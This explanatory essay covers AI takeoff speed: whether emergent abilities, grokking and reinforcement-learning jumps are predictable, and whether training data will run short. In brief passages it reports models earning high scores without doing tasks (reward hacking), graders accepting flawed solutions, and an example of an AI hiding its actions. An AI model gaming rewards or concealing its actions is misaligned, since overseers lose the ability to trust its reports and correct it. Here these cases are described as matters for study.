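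Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92 percent of those jumps in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice, both of which mark an answer as right or wrong. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, the jumps disappeared. They also warned that at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations to search, and a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

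Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain network size. They got similar jumps in recognising handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

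These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the reported ones. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. In the paper, he and his co-authors were more careful and wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that many uses require a completely correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

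Wei also distinguished explaining a jump from forecasting one. After a larger model succeeds, researchers can search for a measure that had been rising smoothly. To forecast the jump, they would have to choose that measure while every model was still failing, and then work out when the exact score would rise. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the probabilities small models gave to correct answers improved while their exact scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this where the jump would come. A forecaster knows how many digits have to be right in a ten-digit sum, but nobody has a similar count for a task such as designing a good experiment.

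Some jumps also remain when answers get partial credit. When models convert words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, the loss on the correct answer also bends sharply as models get larger. Wei accepts that the curve might look smooth if many more model sizes were plotted, but argues that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part. He thinks some behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

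### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in scores by plotting them against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, whatever their size. A small model trained for long enough could therefore reach the same threshold as a large one.

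On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed near chance until loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. Two of these four are collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The others are GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese translation. (Loss depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens, so 2.2 here is not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.)

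Du and colleagues still found a threshold on the exam questions when they replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that may not mean the models knew more. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model knows the answer. Part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores might have come from its guesses becoming less overconfident.

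The dispute was not fully settled by 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that mixing easy and hard questions in one benchmark can also mislead, because the combined score can appear to have a threshold while the scores on each kind of question change more smoothly. A claimed jump is more convincing if it still appears when researchers change the measure, questions and prompt, and if they can find the mechanism behind it.

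### Luck in training

Part of the disagreement may come from training only one model of each size. Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order, and a number called the *seed* fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

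At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The clusters remained under a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, so there was also a real minimum size, though it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

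Developers can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how the chance of an ability rises from one generation of models to the next could not say when it would first appear. Suppose the chance that a training run produces the ability is 20 percent in one generation, 50 percent in the next and 80 percent in the one after. With one run per generation, the ability has a 20 percent chance of first appearing in the first generation, a 40 percent chance in the second and a 32 percent chance in the third.

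*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chance played a similar role in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The paper compared ten models trained with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all twenty models at the two largest sizes did.

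They traced this ability to *attention patterns*, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. They took a model from just before it learned to do a task and gave it a few of the attention patterns it would soon learn. This produced most of the later improvement in performance, so in these cases the jump in the score reflected a real change inside the model. However, the largest of these models had less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's parameters, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on a leading model.

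### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They *fine-tuned* these models, which means that they trained them a little further on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than ordinary ones, and more examples moved the threshold further. The loss at the threshold, E, followed the formula

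E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Snell and colleagues then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks the forecast threshold was close to the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to find out how far ahead the method could reach:

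| Benchmark | What it tests | How much more compute the forecast could span |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

At recent growth rates, training compute quadruples in nine months to a year and doubles in about five or six months. Those intervals give useful warning at today's pace, but they would shrink to weeks if a takeoff made progress ten times as fast. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

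Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a hard benchmark. Their method predicted that models of this type would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The method needs examples of the task, so researchers can use it only to look for abilities they already suspect. They add that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

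Researchers have since found a smooth measure of the kind Wei asked for, at least for some tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still predict the crucial steps well when it reaches them. During training, these measurements predicted later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. But the forecasts follow one model through its training run, so they don't establish that anyone can predict what a much larger model will do.

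### New ways of using a model

An ability can also appear because someone finds a better way to use a model. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, for example, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues reported that this helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Smaller models did better when they answered directly. According to Wei, small models become confused when producing a long chain of reasoning.

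The formula for ten-digit answers helps explain why the benefit of writing out steps arrives abruptly. Suppose a model solves a ten-step problem 20 percent of the time when it answers at once. If it gets each written step right 80 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only 11 percent of the time, so writing them out lowers its success rate. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Writing out the steps starts to help once the model gets about 85 percent of them right.

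The model size at which a technique starts to work can also change. Wei and colleagues describe a way of fine-tuning models to follow instructions that reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions too, so the original threshold depended partly on the method.

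The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses step-by-step prompting as its main example of an unpredictable ability. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work in steps. No curve based on direct answers could have predicted this. Such a discovery can also improve models already in use, without more training compute. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

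### From one task to general ability

A jump in a model's ability to add numbers has little bearing on takeoff by itself. It would imply a jump in general ability only if many other tasks had a threshold at the same model size, or if success at one task made success at many others possible.

The results of Du and colleagues are the best evidence for a shared threshold, since four benchmarks began to improve at the same loss. But the four are only two kinds of test, each in two languages, and the other eight benchmarks had been improving all along. Scores on the four also rose gradually after the threshold. If all 12 benchmarks improved at the same rate once they had started, the average would rise one and a half times as fast after the threshold as before it, without a sudden jump.

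Thresholds in the 2022 survey were further apart. For abilities tested with worked examples in the prompt, they ranged from about 10²² FLOP for recognising toxic comments to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Word in Context. At recent rates of growth in training compute, developers would take three to four years to cover that range. Many of the other thresholds lay between 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the largest models in several families were trained with that much compute. If only the largest model in a family has an ability, the ability will appear to start at that model's compute, even if its true threshold is lower.

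Step-by-step reasoning is a better test because it helps with so many tasks. As reasoning models spread, Epoch AI's combined index began rising about twice as fast, without an obvious leap. The faster pace matters a great deal for how long a takeoff would take, but it is far from a discontinuity that would put AI many years ahead of its earlier trend.

Lacking one skill can also hold back many scores. Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a small language model with 80 different seeds and retrained it on mixtures of news and exam questions. With some mixtures, one group of models scored near zero on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the listed options. The others had learned the format and scored 25 percent or more. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so learning the format could raise scores in all of them at once. But much of that jump would come from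 the test's format, since a model may know some history or law before it learns to answer in the required way.

For takeoff, the most important skill of this kind would be the ability to do AI research without people. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, all of which have to succeed, and a person needs one day to repair each step that the AI gets wrong:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that AI finishes alone | Average repair time with a person's help |
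|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 days |
| 0.99 | 37% | 1 day |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 days |

Someone who tested only whether the AI could finish alone would see it go from almost certain failure to likely success. A laboratory that used the same AI with human help would have seen repair time fall from five working days to one, and then to less than an hour. Its research would have sped up before the AI could work alone, much as Christiano expects. This depends on people being able to find and repair the errors. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions is different, because nobody would help it repair a failed deception.

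## Sudden changes while a model is being trained

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model of fixed size is being trained. The best-known example is *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then becomes nearly perfect on those too. Before the improvement, accuracy on new examples gives almost no sign that it is coming.

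### The original grokking experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to do arithmetic. Their most striking run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

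There are 9,312 such problems. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of them and used the other half for *validation*, which means testing on problems the network has not seen. Training accuracy became close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Validation loss got worse for most of the first 100,000 steps.

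The published chart makes the rise look more abrupt than it was, because it plots training steps on a logarithmic scale. The stretch from 100,000 steps to a million looks short on the chart but is nine tenths of the run. This run is therefore better evidence of a long delay than of a sudden jump. At the batch size used in most of these experiments, the network would also have been trained on each problem about 110,000 times by the end, whereas large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

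### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these pairs early but could add the others only after about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data.

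They then took the finished network apart and found that it treated addition as rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers is the same as adding their angles, and going past a full turn handles the wrap-around. To add a and b, the network scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The number k sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. With k equal to 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so it is hard to tell from the right one. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five terms are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

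To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, and its loss fell by 70 percent. Removing any one of the five increased the loss a lot.

Knowing the five frequencies, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of the method was already in place. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the output lacks those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory. Training had three phases:

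| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Hidden measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

A *circuit* is a group of parameters that together carry out one computation. The circuit for addition was largely complete before performance on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit.

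### Weight decay and the amount of data

The network lost its memorised answers because of *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Parameters stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Memorising the pairs required larger parameters than the rotation method did, so once both could produce the right answers, weight decay shifted the network towards rotation. Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and never grokked without weight decay or something similar.

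Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. They trained it on small random batches, and found that this kind of noise also helps networks generalise.

The amount of data matters because memorising more examples requires more of the parameters, while a general method requires the same amount however many examples there are. On a task about reordering five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the dataset was barely large enough, removing 1 percent of it lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, five such cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared and that the losses on training and unseen pairs still fell sharply, but now together.

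According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used this account of two competing solutions to predict two new effects, which they then observed. In *ungrokking*, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when its dataset shrinks. In *semi-grokking*, a network improves late but only partway.

Grokking is also sensitive to how training is set up. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have seen it in only a limited number of classification tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Whether it appeared depended largely on how large the parameters were at the start of training.

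### Hidden progress on fresh data

A sudden change can happen even when no training data is repeated. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks random strings of bits and asked whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions was odd or even. The networks had to discover which positions mattered. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and an answer based on only two of the right three is no more accurate than a guess. Every training step used new strings, so the networks could not succeed by memorising earlier ones.

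Most of the networks did no better than chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. Some random searches would have succeeded very early, but none of the networks did in a million trials, so they had not simply stumbled on the answer. Their parameters for the relevant positions had been growing all along. Barak and colleagues proved that one simplified network has an error rate of at least 49 percent for nearly all of the time before it succeeds.

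People who expect smooth progress can point to these hidden measures, since something was improving steadily in each case. But Wei's objection to smooth measures applies here too, because a forecaster has to choose the measure before the jump. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated restricted loss before the jump, because they learned which frequencies mattered from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers usually find progress measures this way. Barak and colleagues measured the furthest that any parameter had moved from its starting value, which doesn't require knowing the answer, but they needed a theory of this particular problem to show that the movement was a sign of progress. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

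### Induction heads in language models

Ordinary language models go through at least one sudden change early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers as they trained, focusing on *induction heads*. These are parts of a model that find an earlier copy of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "the Dursleys", an induction head helps the model complete the name when its first token appears again.

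"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how well a model uses what it has already read by comparing its loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. The gap was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, which means the model gave the later token roughly one and a half times as much probability as the earlier one. After that the gap hardly changed, and it was about the same in models of many sizes.

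Induction heads formed during the same part of training. The change also caused a visible bump in the training loss, which is unusual because most new abilities affect too few tokens to change the loss noticeably. Some predictions got worse. For example, in the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became less likely to predict the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" earlier in the text.

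An induction head needs information from an earlier attention head, so a standard one-layer model can't form one. The one-layer models never showed the jump, but when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, they did. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mainly that two changes happened at about the same time, as seen in only 15 snapshots.

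Researchers can sometimes calculate the timing of such a change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a very simple task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples that time. Researchers had already identified induction heads before this study.

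Models seem to store facts by a less dramatic version of the same process. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which a rough circuit for a new fact forms quickly and then becomes more efficient with further training.

### Grokking in large-scale pretraining

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an openly available 7-billion-parameter language model that saw most of its training text only once. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

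Researchers took ten evenly spaced snapshots from OLMoE's pretraining. For each of four subjects (mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific field), they compared 10,000 pieces of training text with 10,000 test questions. They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed there. Test accuracy usually began its steady rise only after the model had memorised a lot of related text, and the delay was longer for harder material. Different groups of questions improved at different times, so there was no single moment when the whole model began to generalise.

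The jumps within each group are weak evidence of sudden change. Li and colleagues mainly studied questions that the model had learned to answer reliably by the end of training, and grouped them by when the answers became reliable. Even if a model learned exactly one question a day, sorting the questions by the date it learned them would produce groups that each went from wrong to right at a particular time. Ten snapshots are also too few to tell a jump from a rise that lasted a tenth of the training run.

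A more useful result is that each text's route through the experts kept changing after the loss on that text had levelled off. Similar texts came to use more similar experts, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. This consistency correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99, compared with −0.58 to 0.55 for validation loss. Developers could calculate this measure during training without any test questions. However, any two quantities that rise steadily over a few snapshots will be strongly correlated, and developers could not use the measure to tell which ability will come next.

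### Jumps in reinforcement learning

The clearest recent jumps in language models come from reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They rewrote the game in a new programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepted any robot whose tape contained a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

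Reinforcement learning could not start from there, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps but stalled with almost no complete solutions. They went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100 percent.

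Each step involved 768 attempts, so a success rate below 1 percent means at most seven complete solutions per step. Those few successes were enough for the model to keep learning, but someone watching the success rate would have seen it stay close to zero for most of the run.

The model made another jump when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Around step 200 its success rate climbed from near zero to about 70 percent. It also solved 60 to 70 percent of new problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, but almost none that needed a different kind of solution. Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution to a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles.

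Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation of when reinforcement learning progresses smoothly and when it jumps. They analysed problems that take L steps, where the model gets a reward only if the final answer is right. If p is roughly the model's chance of getting each step right, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

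p^L × (1 − p)

Problems that are much too hard give almost no signal because the model hardly ever succeeds, and problems it has mastered give little because there is nothing left to improve. Treating p as the same for every length gives:

| Chance of getting a step right | Signal from 5-step problems | From 15-step problems | From 45-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | Almost zero |
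| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

The 5-step problems start the learning, the 15-step ones contribute more to it as p rises, and the 45-step ones become useful last. When Huang and colleagues trained a small network on all three lengths, it progressed from one to the next with only short pauses. When they used only 5-step and 35-step problems, it learned the short ones but stayed near zero on the long ones through the end of training.

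Language models behaved similarly when they learned to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters made no progress in 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths in order, and each one began to improve soon after the one before. With only three, six and nine digits, the model plateaued for a long time before it improved on the next length, and it never learned to multiply nine-digit numbers.

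This suggests that smooth progress in reinforcement learning depends partly on which problems developers provide. A broad mixture of easy, medium and hard problems should produce steady gains. If problems of some intermediate difficulty are missing, performance could plateau and then jump, or never improve further. But Huang and colleagues varied only the length of the problems, and hard research problems differ from easy ones in many other ways.

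### From a jump in training to a takeoff

A jump in training would amount to a takeoff only if the new ability carried AI far past human level. The jumps in these experiments all stopped at some limit. The arithmetic networks could not exceed perfect accuracy, the benefit of induction heads levelled off at about 0.4, and Qwen3-4B mastered one family of puzzles without becoming able to solve very different ones. A model's size and training data limit what it can learn, however quickly it learns.

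A jump early in training also makes no difference to the trend from one finished model to the next. Olsson and colleagues put the induction-head change at about 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for large models. In a three-month run that is the first day or two, so every finished model has the ability. A jump near the end of a run matters more, because if one model stops training just before gaining an ability and its successor trains slightly longer, the two will differ sharply. Some of the jumps between models of different sizes may have happened this way.

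The greater risk is that a developer fails to notice a change in time. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer biomedical questions with rewards from a second model that checked its answers. The reward levelled off around step 50. The answers became much shorter around step 60, the model searched for information less often from about step 110, and it began mixing in other languages around step 140. A developer who tested the model at steps 100 and 200 would have missed the start of the last two problems. None of this happened when the reward from the checker was weaker.

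Frequent tests would catch changes like these, but only if the developer knew which abilities to test for. If, halfway through a three-month training run, a model became able to do AI research without people, its developer could start using that version about six weeks before the run was due to end. The software loop would begin with little warning, though its speed would still depend on the returns to research and the compute available for experiments.

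## Whether training data will run short

Even a very fast AI researcher can't train a model on text that nobody has written. If a shortage of data held AI back, the second premise of the argument for a slow takeoff would be much stronger, because faster research might not remove that limit.

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) separates three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of *quantity*, developers need more of something they already have, such as encyclopaedia articles. In a shortage of *quality*, their data shows the right skill at too low a standard, such as students' solutions to a problem when they need an expert's. In a shortage of *coverage*, the data doesn't show the skill at all. For instance, a company might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built one.

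### How much text there is

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice forecast a shortage of training text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to about 2028. Between the two forecasts, other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models can learn from the same text several times, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

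The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 × 10¹² tokens

After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of this text without making their models noticeably worse, but developers can train on that part more than once, so the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. They give an 80 percent chance that developers will begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

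The date when text runs out depends on how developers use their compute. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta did this with Llama 3, exceeding the recommended ratio about tenfold. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out in 2027 if developers exceeded the ratio fivefold, and in 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

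The revised forecast, which assumed that datasets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, has held up fairly well. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released a year later, on 36 trillion, almost exactly 2.4 times as many. Epoch AI has also published a faster long-run growth rate of 3.7-fold a year. Starting from Qwen3, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026 at the faster rate and in autumn 2027 at the slower one. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, has one much larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This looks like an outlier, since the list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller version that OpenAI released the same day.

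Progress would not stop when the text ran out, because developers could train ever larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as up to about a hundredfold increase in compute would, before it stopped helping. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar answer. For a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than half of the reducible loss comes from the model's limited size. An infinitely large model would remove that part of the loss. With unlimited text, developers would need about 80 times as much compute to get the same improvement, and compute takes roughly three years to grow that much at recent rates. The formula is less trustworthy here than in earlier examples, because 300 trillion tokens is about 200 times what Chinchilla used.

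### Repetition, synthetic data and practice tasks

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but the benefit then falls off quickly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that this limit grows with the amount of training per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer passes if the stock of text stays the same.

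When training data is limited, extra compute doesn't help much without a change of method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with only 200 million tokens of training text and no limit on compute. After too many passes over the text, the models began to *overfit*, meaning they memorised it and got worse at predicting new text. Using larger models didn't help much either. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Penalising large parameters heavily worked better, as did training several models and combining their predictions. These methods keep extracting more from the same text well after ordinary training begins to overfit.

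Developers can also use AI to produce *synthetic data*. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and solutions, a program can discard the incorrect solutions, and developers can train the next model on the rest. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Davidson adds that models trained purely on synthetic data still often do worse than models trained on a mixture that includes human writing.

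For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks for models to practise on more than text for them to imitate. An *environment* is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI in early 2026 and reported that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for at least half a million tasks at those prices.

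Money does not solve the problem of quality. Models often find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, so each grader needs many rounds of fixes. The founder of one company that builds environments said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, said in Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that only so many people could design good attacks for training models to resist hackers.

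AI has begun to relieve this shortage. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) values the data industry at $10 billion and describes how AI agents could speed up every part of building an environment, including interviewing the expert. An agent that interviews an expert well saves that expert's time, but it still has to interview someone who knows how to do the work.

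### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks coverage will be the hardest shortage to overcome. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that fully automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. He says AI becomes good at what it can practise, and AI companies have nothing for it to practise on for most kinds of work.

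He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to write software as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Programmers happened to leave a vast amount of code online, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Claude, for example, can write well about strategy for the board game Dominion, but Reed finds that it doesn't play very well.

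People usually reply that AI will learn to get by with less data. *Sample efficiency* measures how few examples a learner needs to pick up a skill, and today's models do very badly on it. Davidson estimates that they train on between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Reed doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much, because better data seems to explain most of their past gains. He also thinks that a large improvement would not be enough, because even a model that needs a thousandth as many examples can't learn a skill without any.

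An AI in a data centre that simulates the missing experience may be unable to tell whether its simulation is any good. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. If scores are that unreliable in software, they could be even less reliable for running a restaurant or winning an election. An AI that kept improving its scores might appear to be approaching superintelligence while becoming no more useful. The essay's title refers to this danger, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

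Reed also objects that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for until they choose, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He is less sure of this argument, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He concludes that superintelligence in most fields won't arrive until AI has spread through the economy, or until AI companies build their own factories and businesses.

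Coding is an exception because AI companies use their own coding tools and can see the results. But Reed told Transformer that the need for data would slow down AI research as well. That research requires skills such as choosing good experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters, and much of what people know about doing these things isn't written down. He said that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the AI would still need months of recordings, the first attempt at training would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Enough delays like these could stretch a takeoff by several years.

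Self-driving cars are an example of this kind of delay. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that self-driving cars developed through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but took decades because each round had to be safe and practical on real roads. Cars are an especially slow case because mistakes can kill people. An AI learning to keep accounts could make many more mistakes before anyone stopped it.

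ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much difference a shortage of real-world feedback could make. The model in this forum post includes two kinds of research judgement. One is the ability to tell which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because it soon sees the answer. The other is the ability to tell whether a better score means a more useful model. If both improve equally fast, AI surpasses the top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, that happens in February 2029. Nobody has measured the true rate, but on these assumptions weak feedback costs 20 months and does not prevent superintelligence.

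### Why Davidson expects a delay and no more

Davidson agrees that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Developers already get less from scaling up pretraining because good text is limited, and they may have to build training tasks for nearly every part of a researcher's job. Such a delay would postpone takeoff without necessarily prolonging it.

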